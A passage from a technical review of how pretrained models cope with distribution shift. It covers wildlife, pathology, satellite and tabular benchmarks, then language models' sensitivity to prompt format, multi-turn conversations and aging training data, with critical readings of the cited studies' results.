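| FMoW | years | accuracy in the worst region (%) | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Amazon reviews | reviewers | accuracy (%), average (ID) and 10th percentile of reviewers (OOD) | 71.9 | 53.8 |

Macro F1 is the F1 score averaged over species, on a scale from 0 to 100.

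In the Amazon dataset, a model predicts the star rating of a product review from its text. The OOD score is the accuracy for a reviewer near the bottom of the range across reviewers. Some of the 18-point difference would arise by chance even if the model were equally accurate for all reviewers, because each wrote a limited number of reviews. The model, DistilBERT, is small and was pretrained on general text, and pretraining at that scale did not make it equally accurate for everyone. Koh and colleagues also tested reviews of new product categories and reviews from later years, but left these shifts out of WILDS because they caused no appreciable drop in accuracy.

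Koh and colleagues tested three training methods designed for distribution shift on these four datasets, and 11 of the 12 results were worse than with standard training. The exception was a gain of 1.8 points on iWildCam. The methods either penalize differences between domains or concentrate on the domain with the highest error. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021) reports only limited success for methods that also learn from unlabeled data, including self-supervised training, a common form of pretraining.

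### CLIP on the three image datasets

Zero-shot CLIP did badly on all three image datasets. In *Exploring Visual Prompts for Adapting Large-Scale Models*, Bahng, Jahanian and colleagues (2022) compared it with three ways of adapting CLIP to the training data. The table gives OOD accuracy in percent.

| Use of CLIP | iWildCam | FMoW | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 14.1 | 13.5 | 52.7 |
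| With a learned border | 51.7 | 32.9 | 89.8 |
| With a new last layer | 66.7 | 36.3 | 84.9 |
| Fully fine-tuned | 54.9 | 46.6 | 83.3 |

Half of Camelyon17's patches show tumor, so CLIP's 52.7% accuracy is hardly better than guessing. The failure was mostly due to the text prompt. For the learned border, Bahng and colleagues added the same strip of pixels around the edge of every image and trained only those pixels. This raised accuracy at the new hospital by 37 points, and training a new last layer on the unchanged network did almost as well. CLIP's image encoder evidently already produced different outputs for tumor and normal tissue, but the phrase "a tissue region containing tumor" did not capture that difference. All three adapted versions also beat the WILDS baseline, which had no pretraining and scored 70.3%.

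A zero-shot model can meet the weakest standard of "solved" and still be useless. *AutoFT* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports that one of OpenAI's smaller CLIP models had a macro F1 of 8.7 on photographs from iWildCam's training cameras and 11.0 on photographs from new ones. Its score did not fall on the new cameras because it had not been trained on photographs from either group. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the scores to 48.1 and 35.0, which made the model far more useful but opened a 13-point gap between the two groups.

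Larger CLIP networks do better still. When Choi and colleagues published their method, it led the WILDS leaderboard on both iWildCam and FMoW. The table shows some of the results they compared. ViT-L is a large vision transformer.

| Dataset | Network and training | ID | OOD | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | ResNet-50, animals pasted onto other backgrounds | 50.2 | 36.5 | 13.7 |
| iWildCam | PNASNet, standard | 52.8 | 38.5 | 14.3 |
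| iWildCam | CLIP ViT-L, standard | 55.8 | 41.4 | 14.4 |
| iWildCam | CLIP ViT-L, AutoFT | 63.5 | 52.0 | 11.5 |
| FMoW | DenseNet-121, data augmentation | 55.5 | 35.7 | 19.8 |
| FMoW | DenseNet-121, last layer retrained (DFR) | 53.4 | 42.8 | 10.6 |
| FMoW | CLIP ViT-L, standard | 66.9 | 46.1 | 20.8 |
| FMoW | CLIP ViT-L, AutoFT | 72.1 | 51.8 | 20.3 |

For FMoW, the first score is overall accuracy and the second is accuracy in the worst region, so the gap between them also reflects how much accuracy varies between regions.

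With standard fine-tuning, CLIP gained about 3 points over PNASNet on new cameras and about 10 points over DenseNet in FMoW's worst region, but the gaps between ID and OOD scores hardly changed. On the probit scale, too, the FMoW gap is about 0.5 for the DenseNet with augmentation and for both CLIP networks. This fits Miller and colleagues' earlier finding that pretraining moved networks up the FMoW line but not above it.

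Two rows have clearly smaller differences because of data used after pretraining. DFR retrains only a network's last layer, on a smaller and more balanced set of examples, and it roughly halved the FMoW difference with an older and much smaller network. AutoFT searches for a good fine-tuning objective by trying 500 different weighted mixes of nine standard objectives for ten steps each. It scores the results on 1,000 labeled photographs from cameras that are in neither the training set nor the final test, then fine-tunes fully with the best-scoring objective.

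The source of those 1,000 photographs affects the result. Using a smaller CLIP network, Choi and colleagues ran AutoFT's search twice, scoring once on photographs from familiar cameras and once on photographs from other cameras. The second search gave a slightly lower ID score (51.0 against 52.3) but a higher OOD score (38.3 against 35.8). On FMoW, however, AutoFT raised both scores without narrowing the gap between them.

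Averaging a fine-tuned network with its zero-shot version worked well on the shifted versions of ImageNet but not on iWildCam. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) report in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* that an equal mix lowered the OOD score from 35.6 to 30.8. The best mix, with 80% of the weight on the fine-tuned network, reached only 33.1. The zero-shot network has learned so little about the task that adding it mostly dilutes the gains from fine-tuning.

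Their own method splits the network's output into many separate features and penalizes fine-tuning for activating features that were inactive before. It scored 38.1 on iWildCam's new cameras and 42.8 in FMoW's worst region. A much simpler penalty on any change in the output did equally well on FMoW. Both results come from one of the smaller 2021 CLIP networks, and the larger 2024 network still scores much higher.

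More specialized wildlife models have not removed the problem either. BioCLIP adapts CLIP's method to pictures of plants, animals and fungi, and WildCLIP adapts it to camera traps. *WildIng* (2026) says earlier camera-trap methods have improved greatly within the region they were trained on but still struggle with new regions and unseen species. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026), which describes a camera-trap alert system for African wildlife, tested the system's models on three public datasets that had contributed no training images, because classifiers are known to degrade at new locations.

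### Pathology, where specialized pretraining helped

Without pretraining, accuracy on Camelyon17 depends heavily on the hospital. In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), a network trained from scratch on patches from three hospitals correctly classified 96.6% of held-out patches from those hospitals, but only 78.7% from one new hospital and 67.3% from another.

Models pretrained on tissue slides do far better than CLIP when tested at a new hospital. *PRISM* (2026) compares eight pretrained models on all 20 ways of training at one Camelyon17 hospital and testing at another. It reports AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random tumor patch above a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. CLIP averaged 0.849. PLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on captioned pathology images, averaged 0.966, and the six other pathology models scored between 0.984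 and 0.995.

The best of them was Virchow2. Its developers pretrained it on 3.1 million slides from the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, according to *Uncertainty Estimation in Pathology Foundation Models via Deep Mutual Learning* (2026). Camelyon17's hospitals are Dutch, so Virchow2 seems to have learned what tumor tissue looks like in a way that carries over to other laboratories. The comparison between CLIP and PLIP also suggests that the kind of training image matters more here than the training method.

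Pathology models may still be sensitive to the hospital despite these scores, because AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patches. A model could rank them almost perfectly at a new hospital and still call too many of them tumors if all its scores had shifted upward. *PRISM* found that the match between the models' confidence and their accuracy depended mostly on the hospital where they were tested.

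The test also contains equal numbers of tumor and normal patches from each hospital, so a model cannot use signs of the hospital to predict the diagnosis. This excludes one of the most likely causes of failure. In ordinary clinical data, a cancer center contributes more tumors than a general hospital, and a model that can recognize the center's stain might learn to predict tumors from it. Finally, the test covers a narrow sample of what pathologists see, because each Camelyon17 hospital supplied only about ten slides, with most of the tumor patches on two or three of them.

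### Models pretrained on satellite images

The pathology results suggest that pretraining on satellite images might make models for satellite data more robust. Several dozen geospatial foundation models are now pretrained this way. In *EarthShift*, Doerksen and Kerner (2026) tested eight of them on 11 tasks and five types of shift, including new places, times and sensors. All eight did about 20% worse on the shifted data, regardless of their design, size, pretraining or fine-tuning. They were about as robust as general vision models, and even as models trained only on the labels for each task. None was consistently robust. After full fine-tuning, each of the top three models ranked first on only one or two of the five types of shift.

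*MMEarth-Bench* (Gordon, Belongie and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence that pretrained models can do worse in a region missing from their labeled data even when their pretraining included images of it. The benchmark has five tasks based on satellite data: estimating plant biomass, soil nitrogen, soil organic carbon and soil acidity, and predicting which of 100 mammal species live in an area. Gordon and colleagues fine-tuned seven pretrained models on labeled data from the rest of the world and held out Africa, where field measurements are often scarce. Pretraining had certainly included unlabeled images of Africa for five of the models, and probably for the other two. All seven did worse in Africa than on held-out areas elsewhere, on every task except biomass.

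The pretrained models did mostly beat a randomly initialized network, including when Gordon and colleagues gave them only 5% or 50% of the labels. But on data from Africa, that network sometimes did better than models pretrained on ordinary color images, which lack the infrared and other bands that satellites record. Pretraining on satellite images instead of web images had little benefit in the most direct comparison, which was between two versions of Meta's DINOv3.

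Part of the African gap may have causes other than the shift. Four of the tasks are scored by *R*², and if soil nitrogen, for example, varies less within Africa than in the rest of the world, errors of the same size produce a lower *R*² there. Gordon and colleagues also chose the other test areas at random, so many probably lie close to areas used in training, which makes them easier. Training on some African labels and testing on the same African test areas, as Koh and colleagues did with their mixed training sets, would show how much of the gap comes from the shift.

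Crop mapping has produced some of the worst scores. In *Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models for Agriculture Applications*, Shang, Das and Eldawy (2026) fine-tuned three pretrained models (Prithvi, SpectralGPT and SatMAE) to label each pixel of a satellite image by crop or land cover. In each of four US states, they trained a model in one area of roughly 1,000 square kilometers and tested it in another. They scored each crop by intersection over union, which is the area labeled as that crop in both the prediction and the true map, divided by the area labeled as that crop in either. The table gives the average percentage across crops for the two models they tested in all four states.

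| Model | Iowa | North Carolina | California | Minnesota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prithvi | 12.0 | 2.6 | 0.02 | 3.6 |
| SpectralGPT | 10.9 | 26.0 | 7.5 | 23.7 |

SpectralGPT found common crops moderately well in some places, scoring 62% for soybeans in Minnesota. None of the models found winter wheat in any state, and sorghum scores were zero everywhere except in North Carolina, where SpectralGPT scored 5%. Forest and open water were often much easier, so an average over all land cover would make the crop maps look better than they were.

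Shang and colleagues' experiment cannot support their conclusion that the models degrade sharply in new regions, because they did not report scores for the regions used in training. The models may have mapped rare crops just as badly there. The researchers ran each model only once and were still checking SatMAE's results for an error, because its average was 45.7 in Iowa and 3.2 in Minnesota. Adapting the models to a common input format also meant discarding part of SpectralGPT's pretrained network, though Prithvi, which kept its input layer intact, usually did worse.

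*Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model* (2026) cites experiments that used the outputs of Prithvi and Google's AlphaEarth as inputs to simpler models. These models reached an *R*² of nearly 0.80 for corn and soybeans in the United States. When researchers tested them on a country left out of training, in Argentina or sub-Saharan Africa, performance fell sharply and was no better than with simple measures of the light reflected from the fields.

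Satellite models may also remain too confident when their accuracy falls. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 networks on images with simulated cloud and other degradations. Some had been pretrained on satellite or aerial images, and most of the others on everyday photographs. On clean images, the two groups were equally accurate and their confidence matched their accuracy equally well. Under the simulated shifts, the satellite models were no more stable than the others and became more overconfident. On two datasets where every network received the same color images, the average gap between confidence and accuracy at the third level of cloud was 0.44 for the satellite models and 0.25 for the others. The gaps may differ under natural shifts. Users of maps made with these models often have no ground truth to check them against, and *Beyond Accuracy* examined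 152 papers on geospatial models and found none that had measured whether confidence could be trusted.

### Surveys and financial records

Foundation models now exist for tables as well. For a new task, most of them take labeled rows together with the rows to predict and infer the pattern from the labeled rows in a single pass, without updating their weights. They learned to do this during pretraining on a very large number of other tables, many of them artificial.

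Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine tabular foundation models on three shifts. In a US election survey, the models had labeled rows from outside the South and had to predict whether Southerners voted. In a health survey, they had to predict raised blood lead levels in children whose household poverty level differed from that in the labeled rows. In a set of home-equity loans, the share of borrowers who repaid differed between the labeled rows and the test rows. The models generally ranked people less accurately under the shift, with AUROC falling by 0.003 to 0.060. The losses were largest in the health survey and smallest in the election survey.

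These drops are small compared with those in WILDS, but AUROC may understate the harm. If only the share of borrowers who repay changes, AUROC stays the same, even though a lender who relied on the predicted probabilities would misprice the loans.

Loza and colleagues also compared kinds of pretraining. Models they class as pretrained on real tables had the highest average AUROC on shifted data, about 0.79, but also the largest average drop, 0.019, compared with 0.012 for models pretrained on artificial tables. Loza and colleagues conclude that the first group's advantage comes from better in-distribution performance, not greater robustness.

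The grouping is unreliable, though. It puts Google's TabFM among the models pretrained on real data, but the same paper describes TabFM as trained on hundreds of millions of artificial datasets. The "mixed" group contains only Mitra, which was trained on a mixture of two kinds of artificial table. The study also lacks election results for two of the nine models. A sounder finding, which does not depend on the groups, is that models that did better on familiar rows tended to do better on shifted ones, and no model was consistently above that trend. This is the pattern that Miller and colleagues found for images, at least across three datasets.

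This is perhaps to be expected. Training on millions of other tables can teach a model how to find patterns in a table, but not how turnout in the South differs from turnout elsewhere if none of those tables contains that information.

### Why the gaps remain

A shortage of suitable images on the web would explain CLIP's low zero-shot scores and the large improvement from CLIP to PLIP. It does not explain the failures of the satellite models, which had trained on enormous numbers of satellite images, in some cases of the same regions where they failed.

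The difference between pathology and satellites may lie in what changes from place to place. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work in which staining was the main difference between hospitals. The stain changes how a slide looks but not which cells are cancerous, and a model can learn from unlabeled slides that stains vary. But two fields that look alike from space may contain different amounts of nitrogen because of their geology or farming history. More images would not reveal this, because the information is in the soil samples.

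Expert labels also matter because web captions seldom identify a tumor in a patch of tissue, so CLIP had little chance to learn to connect its image features with the right words. In an experiment by Choi and colleagues on similar lymph-node patches, fine-tuning with 32 labeled examples of each class raised CLIP's accuracy from 56.5% zero-shot to 79.5%. However, they drew those examples from the same source as the test. For a new region or hospital, someone has to collect and label examples there, which is the work users hope a pretrained model will spare them.

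The remaining explanation is the fine-tuning data, which usually come from a few places. Gordon and colleagues suggest that either fine-tuning on data from the rest of the world erased what a model had learned about Africa, or pretraining had taught it nothing useful about African soils or species.

Two results are evidence against the idea that fine-tuning's erasure of pretrained knowledge is the main cause, though neither comes from the tasks studied by the researchers who proposed it. On iWildCam, restoring part of CLIP's original weights made the model worse on new cameras. In the corn and soybean experiments, the researchers froze Prithvi, so fine-tuning could not have erased anything, yet the model's outputs were of little use in other countries.

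Narrow data can also harm a model without erasing anything it has learned, by teaching it the kind of dataset bias that pretraining does not prevent. Photographs from other cameras break chance links between animals and backgrounds, which is probably why 1,000 of them helped AutoFT find a better way to fine-tune. Many wildlife projects could label that many photographs, but 1,000 soil samples from a new continent would cost far more.

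## Language models: sensitivity to the form of a prompt

Unlike labeled soil samples, text is abundant on the web, in nearly every style and layout. If broad pretraining makes any kind of model robust, it should make a language model robust to changes in how a question is written.

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text from everything before it, including punctuation, capital letters and line breaks. Two prompts can therefore ask the same thing and still be different inputs, and one form may be much more common in the training data than the other. If the questions and right answers stay the same while the form of the prompts changes, that is a distribution shift, much as when an image classifier processes a familiar animal in a new style of drawing. Here is a multiple-choice question in two formats:

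- Question: Which animal lives on land? || Option (A): sea turtle || Option (B): tortoise || Answer:
- QUESTION - Which animal lives on land? OPTION [I] - sea turtle OPTION [II] - tortoise ANSWER -

In 2023, widely used language models could score very differently on two formats of the same prompt, even though a person would answer both in the same way.

### Accuracy across equivalent formats

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) used a small grammar to generate equivalent prompt formats. Each format consists of fields, and each field has a label (such as "Question"), a separator (such as a colon) and a slot for text. The grammar can change the separators, the capitalization of labels, the spacing between fields and the numbering of options. It never changes the words, and it excludes some layouts that people are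 unlikely to write.

A model's spread on a task is its accuracy with the best format minus its accuracy with the worst. Testing every format in full would take too much computation, so a search program, FormatSpread, uses half its evaluations to look for the best format and half to look for the worst. In each half, it tests the most promising formats on more questions.

The tests covered 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. With only 10 random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points. Several tasks had spreads over 70 points, and the largest was 76, for Meta's open model LLaMA-2-13B. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, tested on 320 formats, had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

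The spread across formats remained substantial in larger models and in models with instruction tuning, which is further training on instructions paired with good responses. Putting more solved examples in the prompt did not remove it either. No format suited every model, so the choice of format could decide which of two models looked better. In 14% of the cases where either LLaMA-2-13B or the much larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points with one format, the other led by at least two points with a different format.

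The spread is the gap between the best and worst formats, so it grows with the number of formats tried and overstates what a typical user loses. But a user cannot easily tell where their own format falls in that range.

Wording can matter as well as layout. In a large 2024 study, Moran Mizrahi and colleagues found significant differences in accuracy between versions of a prompt, as Hua, Tang and colleagues note in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025).

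### How much of the spread comes from scoring

Hua and colleagues dispute that sensitivity to prompts comes mainly from the models. Researchers have often scored answers by fixed rules, such as searching for the answer in one exact form or comparing the probabilities that the model gives to the listed options. If the rule accepts only "B" and the model writes "the tortoise", a right answer may be marked wrong. Different prompts lead to different forms of answer, so the score can change even when the meaning of the answer stays the same.

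To measure this effect, Hua and colleagues had GPT-4o write 12 versions of the prompt template and tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on six benchmarks. Where they could, they scored the responses twice, once by rule and once with another language model as judge. The judge saw the question, the correct answer and the model's response, and decided whether the response meant the same as the correct answer.

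On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% under rule-based scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points with the judge, but that is impossible with so small a standard deviation across 12 templates, so it is probably a misprint for 1.7.)

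The ranking of the models also became more stable. The table gives the average correlation between the models' rankings under different templates. Human annotators also checked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, and the last column gives the share of these questions that the model got either right with all 12 templates or wrong with all 12.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation, rules | Rank correlation, judge | Same result with all 12 templates |
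|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (school science) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |

The correlations for the first three benchmarks come from the same four open models, and those for MATH come from all seven models. On MATH, the rules worked as well as the judge because the scoring program could recognize equivalent mathematical expressions.

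The objection applies to the 2023 results, because Sclar and colleagues mostly scored answers by comparing the probabilities of the listed options. But Hua and colleagues did not retest LLaMA-2 or GPT-3.5, so it is unclear how much of the older models' spread was real.

Their last column is also weaker evidence than they suggest that templates have minimal impact on correctness. Over all six benchmarks, correctness was the same with every template for only 73% of questions, and varied with the template for the other 27%. Random sampling probably explains little of this variation, since the models always chose the most probable next word. Average accuracy can stay almost constant because the gains and losses cancel out, which helps someone comparing models more than a user with a single question.

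A rigid scoring rule can also reflect a real requirement, because a correct answer in the wrong form is a failure when another program has to read it. *ToolTurns* (2026), a test of AI agents in longer dialogues, requires an agent to end each subtask with a specific command. In 56.1% of the dialogues, OpenAI's GPT-OSS wrote its answer as plain text instead, which left the subtask open.

*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) also confirms that scoring by probability favors particular wordings. It scores each option by its most probable paraphrase instead of its original wording. This narrowed the gaps between languages by 1.5 to 2.5 points on ARC and by 0.3 to 1.2 points on another test, HellaSwag. These reductions are small compared with the spreads reported in 2023.

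The judges are also language models, and *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studies how their verdicts depend on the wording of their instructions. This sensitivity is probably a minor problem for Hua and colleagues, whose judges only had to compare a response with a known answer. On ARC-Challenge, each model's average score was nearly the same whether the judge came from OpenAI or Google. The sensitivity matters more when a judge has to decide which of two essays is better.

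### Paraphrases and newer models

Two tests from late 2026 suggest that the effect of a paraphrase depends on how carefully it preserves the meaning. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) studies whose interests language models put first when they make decisions. One model rewrote 285 prompts, two others checked the rewrites, and the study kept the 262 that passed every check. The paraphrases produced no statistically reliable change in behavior across four models. Like the averages in "Flaw or Artifact?", this result could hide changes on individual prompts.

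*AlienBench* (2026) asks models to describe a creature from another planet and scores how novel it is. Across the original prompt and five rewordings, Claude Opus 5.5's average score ranged from 3.80 to 6.57 and GPT-6 Astra's from 2.13 to 5.07. Opus scored higher with the original wording, but Astra scored higher with two of the five rewordings. Each average covers only ten responses, and the rewordings do not all have exactly the same meaning. In one, the creature "evolved" on its planet, which could reasonably lead models to describe a different creature. The results are therefore better evidence that small creative benchmarks are fragile than that the models made errors.

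### Prompts from different users

Researchers wrote or generated the paraphrases in these tests. Real prompts differ in more ways, because people have different goals and habits. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) studies this natural shift with a framework called LENS. It uses data from WildChat, a collection of real conversations people had with OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024.

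Seegmiller and Preum divided the English prompts by time, location and type of user. They defined user types by how early a person first appeared in the data and how many prompts that person sent per day. From these divisions, they made 27 training sets and paired them with test prompts from other periods, places or groups, for 192 ID–OOD pairs. They fine-tuned three pretrained models (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama3-8B) on each training set, which gave 81 models.

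Each of these models was then compared with a matched model, fine-tuned from the same base on prompts from the same source as the test. Both answered 100 test prompts, and GPT-4o judged which response was better. The table shows results for the models with mismatched training data, averaged over the three bases. MAUVE measures the similarity of two collections of text on a scale from 0 to 1. Random samples of WildChat prompts scored 0.96 against each other.

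| What differs | MAUVE | Loses (%) | Wins (%) | Ties (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44 | 37 | 16 |
| User group | 0.61 | 87 | 2 | 9 |
| Location | 0.05 | 88 | 1 | 9 |

The paper's abstract summarizes these results as "large performance drops (73% average loss)". The 73% is the average share of comparisons lost, not a fall in accuracy, so a model could lose most comparisons by a small margin and still give useful answers.

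Within each division, the measured shift between training and test prompts helps predict how often a model loses. As the delay between training and test prompts grew, the prompts became less similar and the models lost more often. Prompts from Tokyo and California were unusually similar for two locations (a MAUVE score of 0.54). The model trained on Tokyo prompts lost 77% of its comparisons on California prompts, compared with an average of 88% across pairs of locations. The larger Qwen model lost about as often as the smaller one.

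The measured shift does not explain the differences between the divisions, though. User groups differed least from one another, yet their models lost about twice as often as those tested on later months. The design of the comparison may be part of the reason. In the tests over time, the matched model trained on all months up to the test month, so much of its data came from the same months as the other model's. In the other tests, the two models' training data came from entirely different groups or places.

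A win rate of 1% or 2% is surprisingly low for a model that differs from its opponent only in 5,000 to 10,000 fine-tuning examples. A few heavy users may account for some of this. Seegmiller and Preum noticed that high-volume users often repeated the same template, and the paper's examples from Pennsylvania include two requests for scripts about college sports teams. A model fine-tuned on one person's repeated requests would have a large advantage on similar requests, whatever the region.

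In the same study, perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, was only slightly higher for the shifted prompts than for randomly chosen ones, and no higher for those from other user groups. Seegmiller and Preum suspect that the models had already seen similar text in pretraining. If so, that exposure did not make up for fine-tuning on the wrong prompts, much as pretraining on images of Africa did not make up for the lack of African labels. But the result covers small models with narrow fine-tuning data, and developers of general assistants can draw on far more varied prompts.

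### Tasks revealed over several messages

The largest losses from a change of form occur when a task is spread over several messages in a conversation. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took 600 tasks normally stated in one message and split each into pieces. In one problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to have 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be until the boy is ready for a snowball fight, then gives his rate, his target and the melting in separate messages. The model replies after each message.

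A second language model simulated the user and selected which piece of the task to reveal next. The researchers tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and solving math problems, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. On average, the models scored 39% lower when they received the task in pieces rather than all at once.

Laban and colleagues tested whether the rewording was responsible by also giving the models all the pieces at once, as a bulleted list in a single message. The models kept 95.1% of their original performance. Smaller models, such as Llama3.1-8B, kept 86% to 92%, and several of the strongest lost nothing. In conversation, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 64.5%, hardly more than Llama3.1-8B's 62.5%. More capable models were thus more robust to rewording but not to having the task spread over several messages.

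Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times and found that most of the loss came from inconsistency between runs. The score in a good run (the 90th percentile) fell by 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. The models often guessed missing details, proposed a full solution too early and kept relying on it after new information contradicted it.

In a further test, the simulated user ended the conversation by restating every piece. GPT-4o then scored 76.6% on four of the tasks, compared with 90.9% when the same pieces arrived as a list with no conversation before them. The final message contained everything the model needed in both cases, so its own earlier replies probably caused the lower score. This makes conversation an unusual kind of distribution shift, because the model produces part of the unfamiliar input.

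The loss is only slightly smaller in newer models. Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found an average loss of 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* (2026). On Python programming, some models lost only 10% to 20%. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that letting models retrieve documents did not generally remove the loss, but at least one model kept nearly all of its single-message performance.

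Tests with real or more varied dialogues also show declines, though these declines are harder to interpret. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 afterward. In "ToolTurns", Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 74.7% on the opening request to 68.6% on the second follow-up. Neither test compares the same question with and without a preceding conversation, so the later questions may simply be harder. "ToolTurns" also notes that its scoring may have hidden where a model had found the information it reused.

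Additional training can remove much of the loss. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) first trained five small models to wait or ask for details when a task was incomplete. They then gave one copy of each model the whole task in a single message and another copy the same task in pieces, and trained the second copy to bring its probabilities for each word of the final answer closer to the first's. After this training, the models reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance on grade-school math problems given in pieces.

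So the models could already solve these problems, but the way they behaved in conversation interfered. Chen and colleagues attribute part of this to standard training after pretraining, which rewards a good immediate reply. Their remedy used simulated conversations much like those in the test, so it is another case of repairing a known shift by training on examples of it.

### Being right every time

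*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how consistently models answer questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 questions in 136 groups of four. Each group has an original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

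The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a group. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Among all 18 models, the gap between solving a group at least once and solving it consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

Part of this drop is expected from chance alone, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with random errors, will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time and 16 in a row 61% of the time. The combined score therefore does not show that a change of form caused the errors, since a model can also fail when it receives exactly the same question again. A variant that changes the objects in a picture also changes the content of the question, not just its form.

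Like ImageNet-A, the exam is built from known model weaknesses, which also makes failures look more common than they are in ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also required that a failure be surprising and easy to explain, like the mistakes people share on social media.

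Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, so most of the remaining errors have more to do with perception than with reading the prompt. Giving the models more time to reason helped far less with perception than with text and symbols.

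## Language models: what happens as the world moves past the training data

A language model's training text ends on some date, but people keep using the model for months or years. Over that time, they change what they ask about and how they phrase their questions.

Time can make a model less accurate in three ways. New events happen after training, so a model trained on text up to 2018 has no information about COVID-19. Language and topics also change, as when "MeToo" became a common word in the news. Finally, the right answer can change even when the input doesn't. For example, "neural network attack" in a paper's title once suggested that the paper was about computer security, but later suggested that it was about machine learning.

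### Splitting the data by date

Researchers used to split text into training and test sets at random, so both sets covered the same years and the test could not detect any of these effects. In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) split text by date instead. They trained one model on text up to September 2017, and a control model on the same amount of text, including some from 2018 and 2019. They then tested how well each model predicted other articles from 2018 and 2019.

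The score was perplexity. If a model gives probability *p*<sub>i</sub> to the *i*-th of *N* words in a text, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*<sub>i</sub>).

A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words, so lower perplexity is better.

The outdated model's perplexity was 6% higher than the control's on one news collection, 8% higher on scientific abstracts and 16% higher on a larger news collection. The differences between these figures mean little, because 6% to 35% of the control's training text came from the test years, depending on the collection. The gap kept growing as the test text got further from the training period, which is more informative. It grew fastest for names and numbers, and faster for politics and sports than for lifestyle topics.

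A model with 60% more parameters had lower perplexity throughout but fell behind at the same rate. By late 2019, it did worse than the smaller control model. The larger model had only 448 million parameters, so this result alone is weak evidence about current models.

### How much the loss depends on the task

How much a language model's performance drops as its training data ages depends on the task. In *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-2 on eight tasks, using labeled data from one period at a time, and tested it on data from the same and other periods. Over five years, the drop in F1 ranged from about 1 point for predicting a Yelp reviewer's rating to about 40 points for predicting a US politician's party from a tweet.

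Luu and colleagues fine-tuned models to predict a politician's party from tweets. On tweets from 2020, a model fine-tuned on 2015 tweets scored 48.4, while one fine-tuned on 2020 tweets scored 78.0. Part of the difference comes from a change in the balance of labels. Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and the reverse was true by 2020. Continuing GPT-2's pretraining on unlabeled 2020 tweets before fine-tuning it on the 2015 labels raised the score only to 50.8. Recent tweets show what politicians now write about, but without labels they help much less in connecting those topics with a party.

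Further pretraining helped more with classifying terms in scientific abstracts, but the date of the text hardly mattered. When GPT-2 was trained on labels from before 2000 and tested on abstracts from 2010 to 2016, further pretraining on old scientific papers raised its score from 57.2 to 66.4, and recent papers raised it to 66.8. GPT-2's original pretraining data evidently contained too little scientific text.

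*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) collected five datasets on which models perform substantially worse as time passes. Accuracy at sorting news headlines by topic fell from 79.4% on the training years to 70.4% on later ones, and accuracy at predicting which patients would soon return to the hospital fell from 73.0% to 61.3%. The paper reports an average drop of 20%, but its main results work out to about 15%. Because Yao and colleagues chose datasets with large drops, neither figure describes a typical task.

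None of the 13 training methods tested was consistently better than standard training. The "neural network attack" example comes from one of the datasets, in which a model predicts a paper's field from its title. On that dataset, training on each year's papers in order raised accuracy on later papers from 45.9% to about 50%. Three methods designed to find patterns common to all periods lowered it to between 35.8% and 42.3%. Such methods may be a poor choice when the relation between the words and the right answer is itself changing.

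### Real decay and the advantage of having seen the test

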